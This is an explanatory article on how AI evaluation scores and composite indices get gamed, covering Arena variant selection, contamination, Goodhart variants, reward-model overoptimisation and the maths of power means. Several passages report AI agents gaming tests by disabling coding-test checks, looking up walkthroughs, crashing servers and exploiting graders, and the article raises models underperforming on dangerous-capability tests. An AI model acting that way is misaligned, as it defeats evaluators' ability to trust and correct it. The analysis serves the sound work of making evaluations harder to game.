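# Protecting AI Evaluation Scores from Gaming: Composite Indices, Multi-Factor Trust Scores and Self-Referencing Loops

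## What AI evaluation scores measure and who games them

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, or how much harm it could cause. Most evaluations use a benchmark, which is a set of tasks and a method of grading the results. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they care about.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) describes how a good place on a public leaderboard brings a developer market position, investment and the attention of regulators. Because these rewards depend on the score, anyone who can raise the score more easily than they can improve the system has a reason to do so. Gaming means raising a score without a matching improvement in the quality it is meant to measure. The wider pattern, in which pressure on a measure weakens its link with the goal, is usually called Goodhart's law.

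### From a goal to a decision

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the Intelligence Index, a score in current use that the testing company computes for language models from nine benchmarks. The coding company Cognition built one of these benchmarks, FrontierCode 2.0, with maintainers of open-source software, the people who decide which changes enter a project.

FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a model can write code that a maintainer would accept. Nobody can test that across all software, so the benchmark uses a sample of 132 tasks, each requiring a change to a real project. A developer who knows which kinds of task count can game the score by concentrating training on them and neglecting everything else. Truong and colleagues argue that this is rational even when no test questions leak. If the tasks or their solutions do leak, a high score may reflect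 recall.

The score for a system's output also depends on how the system is tested. FrontierCode tests agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Artificial Analysis gives each agent three attempts per task, with up to 500 turns per attempt, and runs it in a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and returns the results. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five things that jointly produce the score: the system, the harness, the budget for drawing out the system's best performance, the population of tasks, and any earlier exposure to the answers. Leaderboards typically publish only the model's name and score. A developer can exploit this by submitting a specially tuned version, or by quoting a result that took far more computing than a customer would pay for.

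Even when no one is gaming a score, it can be unclear which system the score measures. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, about 8% of the tasks given to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in an earlier version of the Intelligence Index went to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring it with its refusals and fallbacks included.

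A grader then scores the output. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a person, or a language model, known as an LLM judge. FrontierCode uses both a program, which runs tests that the benchmark's makers hold back, and an LLM judge, which applies a rubric. An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking check, or if a scanner that reviews the agent's steps flags the agent for looking up the solution. A program checks only what its author thought to check, while a person or an LLM judge can mistake a polished answer for a correct one.

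Artificial Analysis then averages the attempts at each task, averages the results across tasks, and gives that average a weight of 15% in the index. Someone who wants a higher index score by any means will work on whichever of the nine benchmarks takes the least effort to raise the index by a point.

The leaderboard ranks the totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that in March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of one another, with the leader at 1,503, on Arena, a leaderboard where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. With gaps this small, a modest distortion can change who comes first.

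Developers use evaluation results to decide how to release a model. In 2026 Anthropic tested its model Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological risks before deployment. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. On that basis the company released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is convenient for the developer, which creates a temptation to let the model underperform.

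Developers still make decisions about models when test scores can no longer guide them. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, meaning that it scored too near the top for the tests to be informative. METR found that Anthropic had based its conclusion primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

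### Developers, models and outsiders

Developers do most of their gaming before the test, because they control the training data and choose what to submit. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers from the model developer Cohere and several universities and institutes identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Publishing the best result from many variants inflates the score even if the variants are equally good, because scores vary partly by chance and the highest one benefited most from it.

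LM Arena, the platform's operator, disputed the paper. BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis”* reports that the operator denied treating any company unfairly, listed what it called factual errors, and pointed out that its policy of allowing private tests had been public for some time. So the dispute is mostly about whether private testing favoured the largest companies. LM Arena did criticise Meta for submitting a version of Llama 4 tuned to please human voters, saying this fell short of what it expects from developers.

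A developer that hosts its own model has another way to game a test, because every question passes through its servers. TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* relays an online commentator's suspicion, from October 2026, that the Chinese company MiniMax recorded Artificial Analysis' private knowledge questions during the evaluation of one model and trained the next model on them. The commentator reworded one question so that the correct answer changed, and reported that only the new MiniMax model still gave the old answer. This evidence is weak because the question came from the published part of the test. The experiment may show that the model had memorised a public question, but it cannot show that anyone captured the private ones.

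Models can game a score during the test itself. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the records of past tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. Some agents had found walkthroughs of security challenges online. Others had disabled the checks in a coding test, or crashed a server they were supposed to break into through a specific flaw. Hamin and Edelman call it solution contamination when an agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming when it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. Angulo and colleagues similarly distinguish between a system gaining knowledge of the correct answer and a system changing how its answer is marked without changing the answer.

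Saying that a model games an evaluation implies nothing about its motives. In its background to the same work, NIST judges whether a measurement is valid by what the evaluator intended, and does not consider whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. An open loophole also unfairly penalises models that do the task as intended. Models differ widely in how often they exploit graders. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which summarises tests by the startup Gray Swan, reports rates from 0.8% to 62.8% in one set of 25 scenarios.

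Outsiders supply judgments that go into the score, though they neither build the system nor take the test. A voter can favour a product for reasons unrelated to its quality. One person can open many accounts and present them as independent (Sybil identities), and a trader in ratings can sell good reviews. Truong and colleagues note that crowd votes reflect the biases of whichever users take part, so distortion also arises without cheating. Firms that publish ratings may have commercial ties to the companies they rate. Gray Swan, for example, developed safety tests jointly with Nvidia, whose models it also assesses; it says that it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control.

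### Honest error and real improvement

A surprising score is often a measurement problem. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI in which the same model scored from 74% to 80% depending on the test's configuration. On a software-repair benchmark, changing only the harness moved one model's result by up to 15 percentage points. The company serving the model made the largest difference. GLM-4.6, an open model, reached around 80% on a science test through some hosts and less than 40% through others, where faults such as cut-off responses and wrongly transmitted settings can spoil the answers.

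Bad questions add further error to scores. Stanford HAI cites rates of invalid questions from 2% on one benchmark to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Its chart labels these figures as precision at 50, which normally means the share of truly invalid questions among the 50 that a detection method ranks as most suspect, so 42% is probably not the rate for GSM8K as a whole.

Errors like these can raise or lower a score without anyone intending it. They become gaming when a developer tries several legitimate configurations and reports only the one with the best score. Real improvement should persist on new tasks of the same kind and under settings the developer did not choose.

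### Contamination and training for the tested task

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, or in places where the model can look them up. It is easy to raise scores by contaminating the data on purpose. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports training dozens of language models on text with varying numbers of copies of a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

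A developer can raise a model's scores without using leaked test questions by training it on the kind of question that tests contain, such as multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and measured its effect. They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When every model was given the same additional training on relevant tasks, the lead shrank to about half a point on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

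Memorised questions could explain the original lead, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took two other benchmarks on which newer models had no significant advantage and presented the same questions as multiple choice. Newer models then led by 11 to 12 points. The content had not changed, which suggests that they handle the format better.

Those models are old now, but a later study found the same effect. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) examined models specially trained for mathematical reasoning. According to their developers, these models beat the base model they came from by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained all the models on the benchmark's own questions, using one correct answer to teach the format and then rewarding each model for agreeing with its own majority answer. The average gap almost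 vanished. One family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its advantage, which suggests that its original training had improved more than its familiarity with the task.

Whether such training counts as gaming depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The training is a real improvement for a buyer who needs a system to answer multiple-choice questions, but it misleads one who reads MMLU as a measure of knowledge. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues posed the MMLU questions without listing the options, the newer models' lead nearly disappeared. The researchers propose giving every model the same preparation before the test.

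The two practices are sometimes hard to tell apart. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied training examples that share the substance of a test question in different words. In the training data of the open model Olmo 3, they found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises. They also trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark, at a rate they considered realistic. Scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points, so the models had learned something beyond those specific questions. In their wider experiments, the gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, although some of those tests were weak. On one, Olmo 3 performed barely better than guessing.

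Papers use the word "contamination" for different things. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) applies the term "task contamination" to a benchmark's practice examples in training data, and Angulo and colleagues count heavy exposure to a question pattern as "distributional" contamination. Reserving the word for leaked questions and answers, including reworded ones, is clearer because leaks and extra practice need different remedies. Removing leaked items from the training data doesn't correct for one model having had more practice than its rivals.

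### Composite indices and multi-factor trust scores

A composite index combines several results into one number using a fixed formula, usually a weighted average. The Intelligence Index, for example, gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Some indices use a more elaborate formula. For its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI statistically estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the results of models that took several of them. The index may therefore give a low rating to a model that excels only in a narrow field.

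A multi-factor trust score combines evidence from separate sources, such as test results, records of how the system behaved in use, and the judgments of independent people. It limits how far strong results on one kind of evidence can make up for weak results on another. It can be a single score or a profile with several entries.

People use both terms loosely. Many products sold as trust scores are weighted averages, while the Intelligence Index contains gates, which are minimum requirements that cap or zero a score when a system misses them. In its benchmark of office workflows, a task earns nothing if the model violates a single guardrail, however much of the work it completed. A score's name is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists gaming. Three properties are more informative.

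Compensability is the degree to which a high score on one component can offset a low score on another. In the Intelligence Index, ten extra points in coding make up for ten points lost in science. The guardrail rule does not allow this kind of offsetting within a task.

Several components may also share an error because they rely on the same source, even if they look like independent confirmation. For example, Artificial Analysis uses a single judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to grade three benchmarks that together carry 30% of the index, so an answer style that misled this judge could raise all three results.

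The last is how hard the evidence is to forge, meaning to produce without the quality it is supposed to show. A vote from a free account takes almost no effort to fake. A pass on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another component of the index, is much harder to fake because the grading program runs in a container that the agent cannot reach and every test has to succeed.

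## How pressure on a measure breaks its link with the goal

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In a 1975 article on Britain's experience, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". For example, a central bank may notice that two quantities move together. If it then steers one to move the other, the pattern may disappear.

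The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics, in versions dating back to 1969. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it monitors. In 1976 he applied this to schools. He wrote that achievement tests can be a good sign of general achievement when teachers aim at general competence, but that they stop being a good sign once test scores become the goal of teaching, and the teaching suffers too.

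Writers usually credit the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in 1997. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits Keith Hoskin with the modern formulation in 1996. The sentence does not explain why a measure fails, which an evaluator needs to know to choose a remedy.

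### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cannot observe the goal, so accepts only options whose proxy reaches some threshold. In AI evaluation, the regulator could be a buyer who considers only the top five models, or a developer that keeps the training run with the best benchmark result. A Goodhart effect occurs when such optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal. The paper distinguishes four variants, which often occur together.

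Regressional failure comes from noise. Almost every proxy contains some error, so anyone who selects high scores also selects favourable errors. The model at the top of a leaderboard is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because evaluators can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to discount a high score.

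Extremal failure happens when a relationship holds for ordinary cases but not for extreme ones. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds faster than it was designed to measure. A similar problem affected steerability, an Arena score for agents that measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that the newest models need fewer corrections, and that the score did not reward this. In September 2026 Arena began to score every turn it could judge. The safeguard is to recheck the proxy against the goal at the level the best systems have reached.

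In causal failure, the people who rely on a score raise it by changing something that does not advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Pupils do better on two different tests, but their result on one now gives less information about their result on the other. A developer does the same, even with no intent to deceive, when it trains a model on multiple-choice questions and then reads the higher MMLU score as a gain in knowledge. The evaluator can find the problem with an experiment, such as removing the answer options or giving every model the same preparation.

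Adversarial failure requires another party that has its own goals and knows how the regulator will use the score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the variant closest to Campbell's law. The variant includes the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. An agent that disables the checks in a coding test behaves similarly. Because an adversary can exploit noise, extreme cases and causal shortcuts, the evaluator has to limit what the adversary can see, choose or alter.

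### How noise inflates a high score

Suppose that a model's score is its true quality plus noise, that the two are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution, with noise averaging zero. The expected quality of a model with a known score is then:

average + (score − average) × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(noise))

Here "average" is the mean quality of all the models, and "var" is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If true quality on a leaderboard averages 1,200 points with a standard deviation of 20, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the variances are 400 and 100 and the fraction is 0.8. A model that scores 1,250 is 50 points above average, so its expected quality is 1,240. If the noise had a standard deviation of 20, the fraction would fall to one half and the expected quality to 1,225. The top scorer is still the best choice if every score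 is equally noisy, but a buyer should expect its quality to be lower than its score.

A developer can also inflate a score by testing N equally good variants and publishing only the highest result. On average, the published score exceeds the variants' true quality by the expected maximum of N noise draws. *The Leaderboard Illusion* proves that the best of two or more scores is too high on average whenever the scores vary at all. With 27 variants and normally distributed noise, the excess is about two standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the noise in a score.

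On Arena the standard error shrinks as votes accumulate. According to the paper's formula, it is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, for a model that faces equally strong opponents. That gives 11.0 points after 1,000 votes, the fewest Arena accepts before listing a model, and 6.3 points after 3,000. The expected inflation follows from these values:

| Equally good variants | Excess in standard errors | Excess at 1,000 votes each | Excess at 3,000 votes each |
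|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The first few variants add the most to the score. Even 13 points matter when the leading companies' scores are as close as they were on Arena in March 2026. Readers could subtract the expected excess if they knew how many variants the developer had tried, so *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that developers disclose the number.

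### What the Arena figures measure

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports figures for several different effects, which are easy to confuse. The count of 27 variants comes from 5,864 Arena battles collected between January and March 2025, in which the researchers asked the anonymous models which company had made each one. Twenty-seven models on the main leaderboard identified themselves as Meta's, as did 16 more on the leaderboard for tasks with images. This method is approximate because models can be wrong about their origin, and several of the Arena operator's own experimental models answered that they came from OpenAI or Google.

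The paper's estimate of the benefit comes from a simulation. In the simulation, variants differed in true quality around an average of 1,200, and the best of 20 scored about 50 points more than a single submission would. A summary box in the same paper gives an inconsistent figure of about 100 points for ten variants. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, objected that the larger figure depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and that the simulation mixed real differences between models with luck.

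LMArena also simulated identical variants using real Arena data. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it uses an approximation that overstates the expected maximum. The table above gives 14. The two sides therefore roughly agree about the effect of luck and disagree mainly about variants that really differ.

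In another example from the appendix, the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the best of 50 gains about 56 points. With noise of 6.3 points, the formula for discounting noise gives a fraction of 400 / (400 + 40), or 0.91, so roughly nine tenths of the winner's lead over the average variant is real. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, which is a good answer for someone who will use exactly that model.

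That answer is weaker for someone comparing companies, because in the researchers' simulation a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one when its developer could test many variants and the stronger family had only one submission. A "real" difference on Arena is also only a difference in how voters respond, so a variant may win through its style. Meta's Llama 4 entry raised that problem. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), Arena's operators released more than 2,000 battle results for inspection and announced that they would add the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard.

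The researchers also tested the effect on Arena itself. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. But a developer who can withhold the lower score still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. These intervals also overlap slightly, so luck may explain part of that gap.

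### Unequal access to data

Private variants give a developer data as well as scores, because every battle sends it a user's question. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, not the paper's 8.8%. The figures differ largely because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

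Past questions are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the advantage, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, while the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The paper's "112%" is the relative increase between these win rates and doesn't directly measure points gained on Arena. The same training lowered the MMLU score from 66.5% to 65.9%.

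LMArena pointed out that an LLM judge, not human voters, grades ArenaHard. The researchers had chosen the test because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. Goodhart's original warning applies to that figure, since a correlation across existing models may not hold once someone trains a model on similar questions. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve a model's results on Arena-like questions under an LLM judge, but it is uncertain how much it would raise the model's score with human voters.

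### How Arena changed its rules

In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. LMArena's September *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) marks the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes have come in after release, without giving a number. It also commits LMArena to publishing a list of retired models. The researchers had found that 205 of 243 public models were effectively withdrawn from battles, while LMArena's code listed only 47 as retired.

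Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), updated in April, addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy that also covers agents, still lets developers test several private variants and receive the results privately. The only stated limit is the system's capacity. Arena has therefore not adopted two of the paper's main recommendations, to publish every variant's score permanently and to set a public cap on variants, for example three at a time.

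Fresh votes remove the effect of luck because voters cast them after the developer has made its choice. If Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation, the effect fades gradually. For a model that starts with 3,000 votes and an excess of 13 points, 2,000 fresh votes reduce the excess only to about 8 points. Arena can also leave the old votes out, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

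### When a higher score means a worse result

Independent, normally distributed noise makes a high score weaker evidence of quality, but it cannot make quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues observed such a fall in experiments with reward models. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train language models.

Human judgments would have cost too much for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the results to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

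They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers earn higher proxy scores. The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Two curves fitted the gold score R:

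- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α determines the early gain, and β determines the later decline. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Beyond that point, the selected answers are worse than unselected ones, although the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose this curve using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

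A developer that picks its best variant by Arena score is also doing best-of-n sampling, but with whole models instead of answers. Choosing from 27 variants is mild selection as measured by KL divergence, which is about 2.3, compared with 10 for choosing from 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may reward length even where it no longer helps. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early. The experiment is a limited guide to human judgment because the gold and proxy models were closely related and may have shared errors that people would notice. The researchers also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately,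 and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

Some later training methods learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

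### Rare but very large errors

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether over-optimising a measure is merely useless or does harm depends on the tail of the measure's error, meaning how often very large errors occur. With light tails, as in a normal distribution, large errors are so rare that an extremely high score usually requires some real quality as well. With heavy tails, the highest scores may consist almost entirely of error.

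Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the usual precaution of penalising a model for moving far from its original behaviour in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They show that when the error in the reward is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful, but when it is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they examined were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

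A loophole in a grading program resembles a heavy tail. The program may grade almost all solutions correctly but give full marks to a rare kind that does none of the required work. The theorem does not apply directly because test scores have a maximum, but a strong search for high scores will similarly tend to find these solutions.

Error may also depend on the goal, as when long answers are both more informative and overrated. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes the problem formally without assuming that the two are independent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still names the work by Gao and colleagues as its closest predecessor, and notes that they varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect. Finding accurate laws remains a goal of the newer work, so an evaluator cannot yet calculate how much preference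 data would keep a given proxy safe.

### What more data can fix

More data is the right remedy for noise. Four times as many votes halve the standard error, which also halves the benefit of publishing the best of many equally good variants.

A constant bias doesn't shrink in this way. In 2026 Arena began to turn some ordinary chats into battles between two models. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. More votes would have made the scores more precise without removing these biases, so Arena added a term for each bias to the statistical model that calculates the scores.

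The source of the training data affects extremal failure. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing the optimisation into k rounds and training a new reward model on fresh judgments before each one. Under simplifying assumptions, this raises the final gold score by βd log(k), because each new reward model is trained on the kind of answer the system gives at that point. The loss from noise stays the same. A later section examines another possible defence, combining several reward models.

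Causal failure can persist however much similar data the evaluator collects. A model that has practised the multiple-choice format would have the same advantage on a thousand more multiple-choice questions. The evaluator has to change the format or the model's preparation and see whether the advantage remains.

When developers try to game a score, collecting more data can even make the problem worse. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing three private variants instead of one raised the researchers' share of the questions collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. Each additional battle makes Arena's scores more precise, but it also gives developers another question to train on. Drawing test questions at random from a large hidden pool makes such training less useful, and publishing every variant's score prevents developers from choosing which result to show.

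## How a composite index is built and where it is cheapest to game

The failures described so far can happen with a single measure. A composite index combines several, so no test decides the result alone, but anyone who wants a higher total can choose which component to raise. The formula determines how much raising each component adds to the total, so whoever builds the index also decides, usually without meaning to, where gaming takes the least effort.

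### From components to a total

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard guide to building these indices. It deals with rankings of countries, but the same steps apply to rankings of AI systems.

The builder first defines the concept and then chooses components that represent it. The handbook warns against starting from whatever data are available, which is tempting in AI because public benchmarks are cheap to run. The builder also needs to handle missing data carefully, because missing values can differ from known ones. People with high incomes, for instance, are less likely to report them. Similarly, a developer may publish only flattering results. If the index fills the gaps with the average score of other models, the developer gains by withholding every result below that average.

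The next step is normalisation, which puts components with different units on one scale. This is commonly done with the min-max method, which subtracts the lowest score in the group and divides by the range. Suppose models' coding scores run from 60 to 80 and their science scores from 10 to 90. On a min-max scale of 0 to 100, one original coding point becomes 5 points and one original science point becomes 1.25. With equal weights, gaining a point in coding therefore raises the total four times as much as gaining one in science. If a model with a coding score of 0 joins the group, the coding range grows to 80 and the two points count equally, even though the other models' original scores haven't changed.

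Normalisation makes numbers comparable, but it doesn't give the qualities behind them a sensible common unit. Whether five points of truthfulness are worth five points of speed depends on the user. The builder answers that question by setting weights, which the OECD handbook calls "essentially value judgements", and equal weights are a judgement too. In a weighted average, the weights determine how much a gain on one component offsets a loss on another. If one component has a weight of 15% and another 5%, a one-point gain on the first offsets a three-point loss on the second, regardless of how important the builder thinks each one is.

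After combining the components, the builder should repeat the calculation with other weights, normalisations and components to see how much the result depends on these choices. The handbook does this for an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Finland ranks first under all five weighting methods, but Norway's rank ranges from 5th to 16th. One of the methods, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that suit it best, and three countries tie for first. AI developers do something similar informally when each advertises the benchmarks on which its own model leads.

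### How far a strength can offset a weakness

A family of formulas called power means covers the most common ways of combining scores. With scores s₁ to sₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1, the total is:

M = (w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + … + wₙsₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls compensability. At p = 1 the formula is the weighted arithmetic mean, in which a gain on one component fully offsets an equal loss on another of the same weight. As p falls, weak components pull the total down further. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for four equally weighted scores is the fourth root of their product. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit the total approaches the lowest score.

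Take two systems tested on four equally weighted components. System A scores 70, 70, 70 and 70, while system B scores 95, 95, 80 and 10. The last two columns show B's total if its developer adds ten points to one component:

| Formula | p | A | B | B with 10 raised to 20 | B with 80 raised to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 70 | 70 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 70 | 51.8 | 61.6 | 53.4 |
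| Harmonic mean | −1 | 70 | 30.0 | 47.9 | 30.3 |
| Lowest score | −∞ | 70 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The two systems have the same arithmetic mean. A buyer who needs all four abilities would prefer A, and every stricter formula ranks A higher.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the same family of means to published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten cognitive abilities. The arithmetic mean was 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would have made the geometric mean zero too, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. The 16% depends heavily on that arbitrary number, and one ten times as large would have raised it to about 20%. Fourati considers the harmonic mean too harsh for uneven systems and proposes averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%.

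The OECD handbook regards the geometric mean as a compromise, because it still allows some offsetting. For goals that should not offset each other at all, the handbook suggests methods that compare systems pair by pair and use only which one is ahead on each component. These methods prevent a huge lead on one component from earning extra credit, but they don't protect against a serious weakness. B beats A on three of the four components, so a pairwise comparison with equal weights puts B first, however badly it does on the fourth. The easiest way to game such a rule is to beat a rival narrowly on most components and abandon the rest.

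### Where effort pays best

By the power-mean formula, a small improvement in component i raises the total by about wᵢ × (M/sᵢ)^(1−p) per point. Someone who wants to raise the total with the least effort works on the component where this gain is largest relative to the effort needed for an extra point.

With an arithmetic mean, raising a component by one point raises the total by that component's weight. The best target is therefore the component with the most weight relative to the work needed to gain a point, which need not be the one with the largest weight. If a point on a component weighted 15% takes three days of work, each day adds 0.05 points to the total. If a point on a component weighted 5% takes half a day, each day adds 0.1. Gaining a point often takes the least work where a benchmark has a predictable format or public questions, because a developer can train for the test directly.

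Under a geometric mean, the weakest component is the best one to game. Raising B's lowest score from 10 to 20 adds 9.8 points to its total, compared with 2.5 under the arithmetic mean. At the starting scores, an extra point on that component raises the total 9.5 times as much as an extra point on a component where B scores 95. Under the harmonic mean, it raises the total about 90 times as much. The OECD handbook describes this as an advantage because it gives countries a stronger incentive to address their worst problems.

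The incentive is the same for someone who fakes the improvement. If B's weak component is a user rating that anyone can inflate with free accounts, the geometric mean nearly quadruples the reward for inflating it. It also magnifies honest errors in low scores. If B's score of 10 is off by three points either way, the arithmetic mean moves by less than a point, but the geometric mean can land anywhere from about 47 to 55. A stricter formula is therefore useful only if low scores are accurate and hard to forge.

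### Components that measure the same thing

Adding components may not make an index broader. If two components measure the same ability, that ability receives the sum of their weights. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) presents a way to detect this overlap and applies it to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, where Hugging Face ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks.

The method starts from a table with one row per test and one column per model. Subtracting each row's average removes differences in difficulty between the tests. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the remaining variation into independent axes. Each axis has a singular value σ, whose square is proportional to the variation along that axis. The effective dimensionality is:

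ED = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

ED for six scores ranges from 1, when all the variation lies along one axis, to 6, when six axes share it equally. On the leaderboard, the first axis accounted for about 76% of the variation, so ED could be at most 1/0.76², or roughly 1.7, which matches the calculated value of 1.7.

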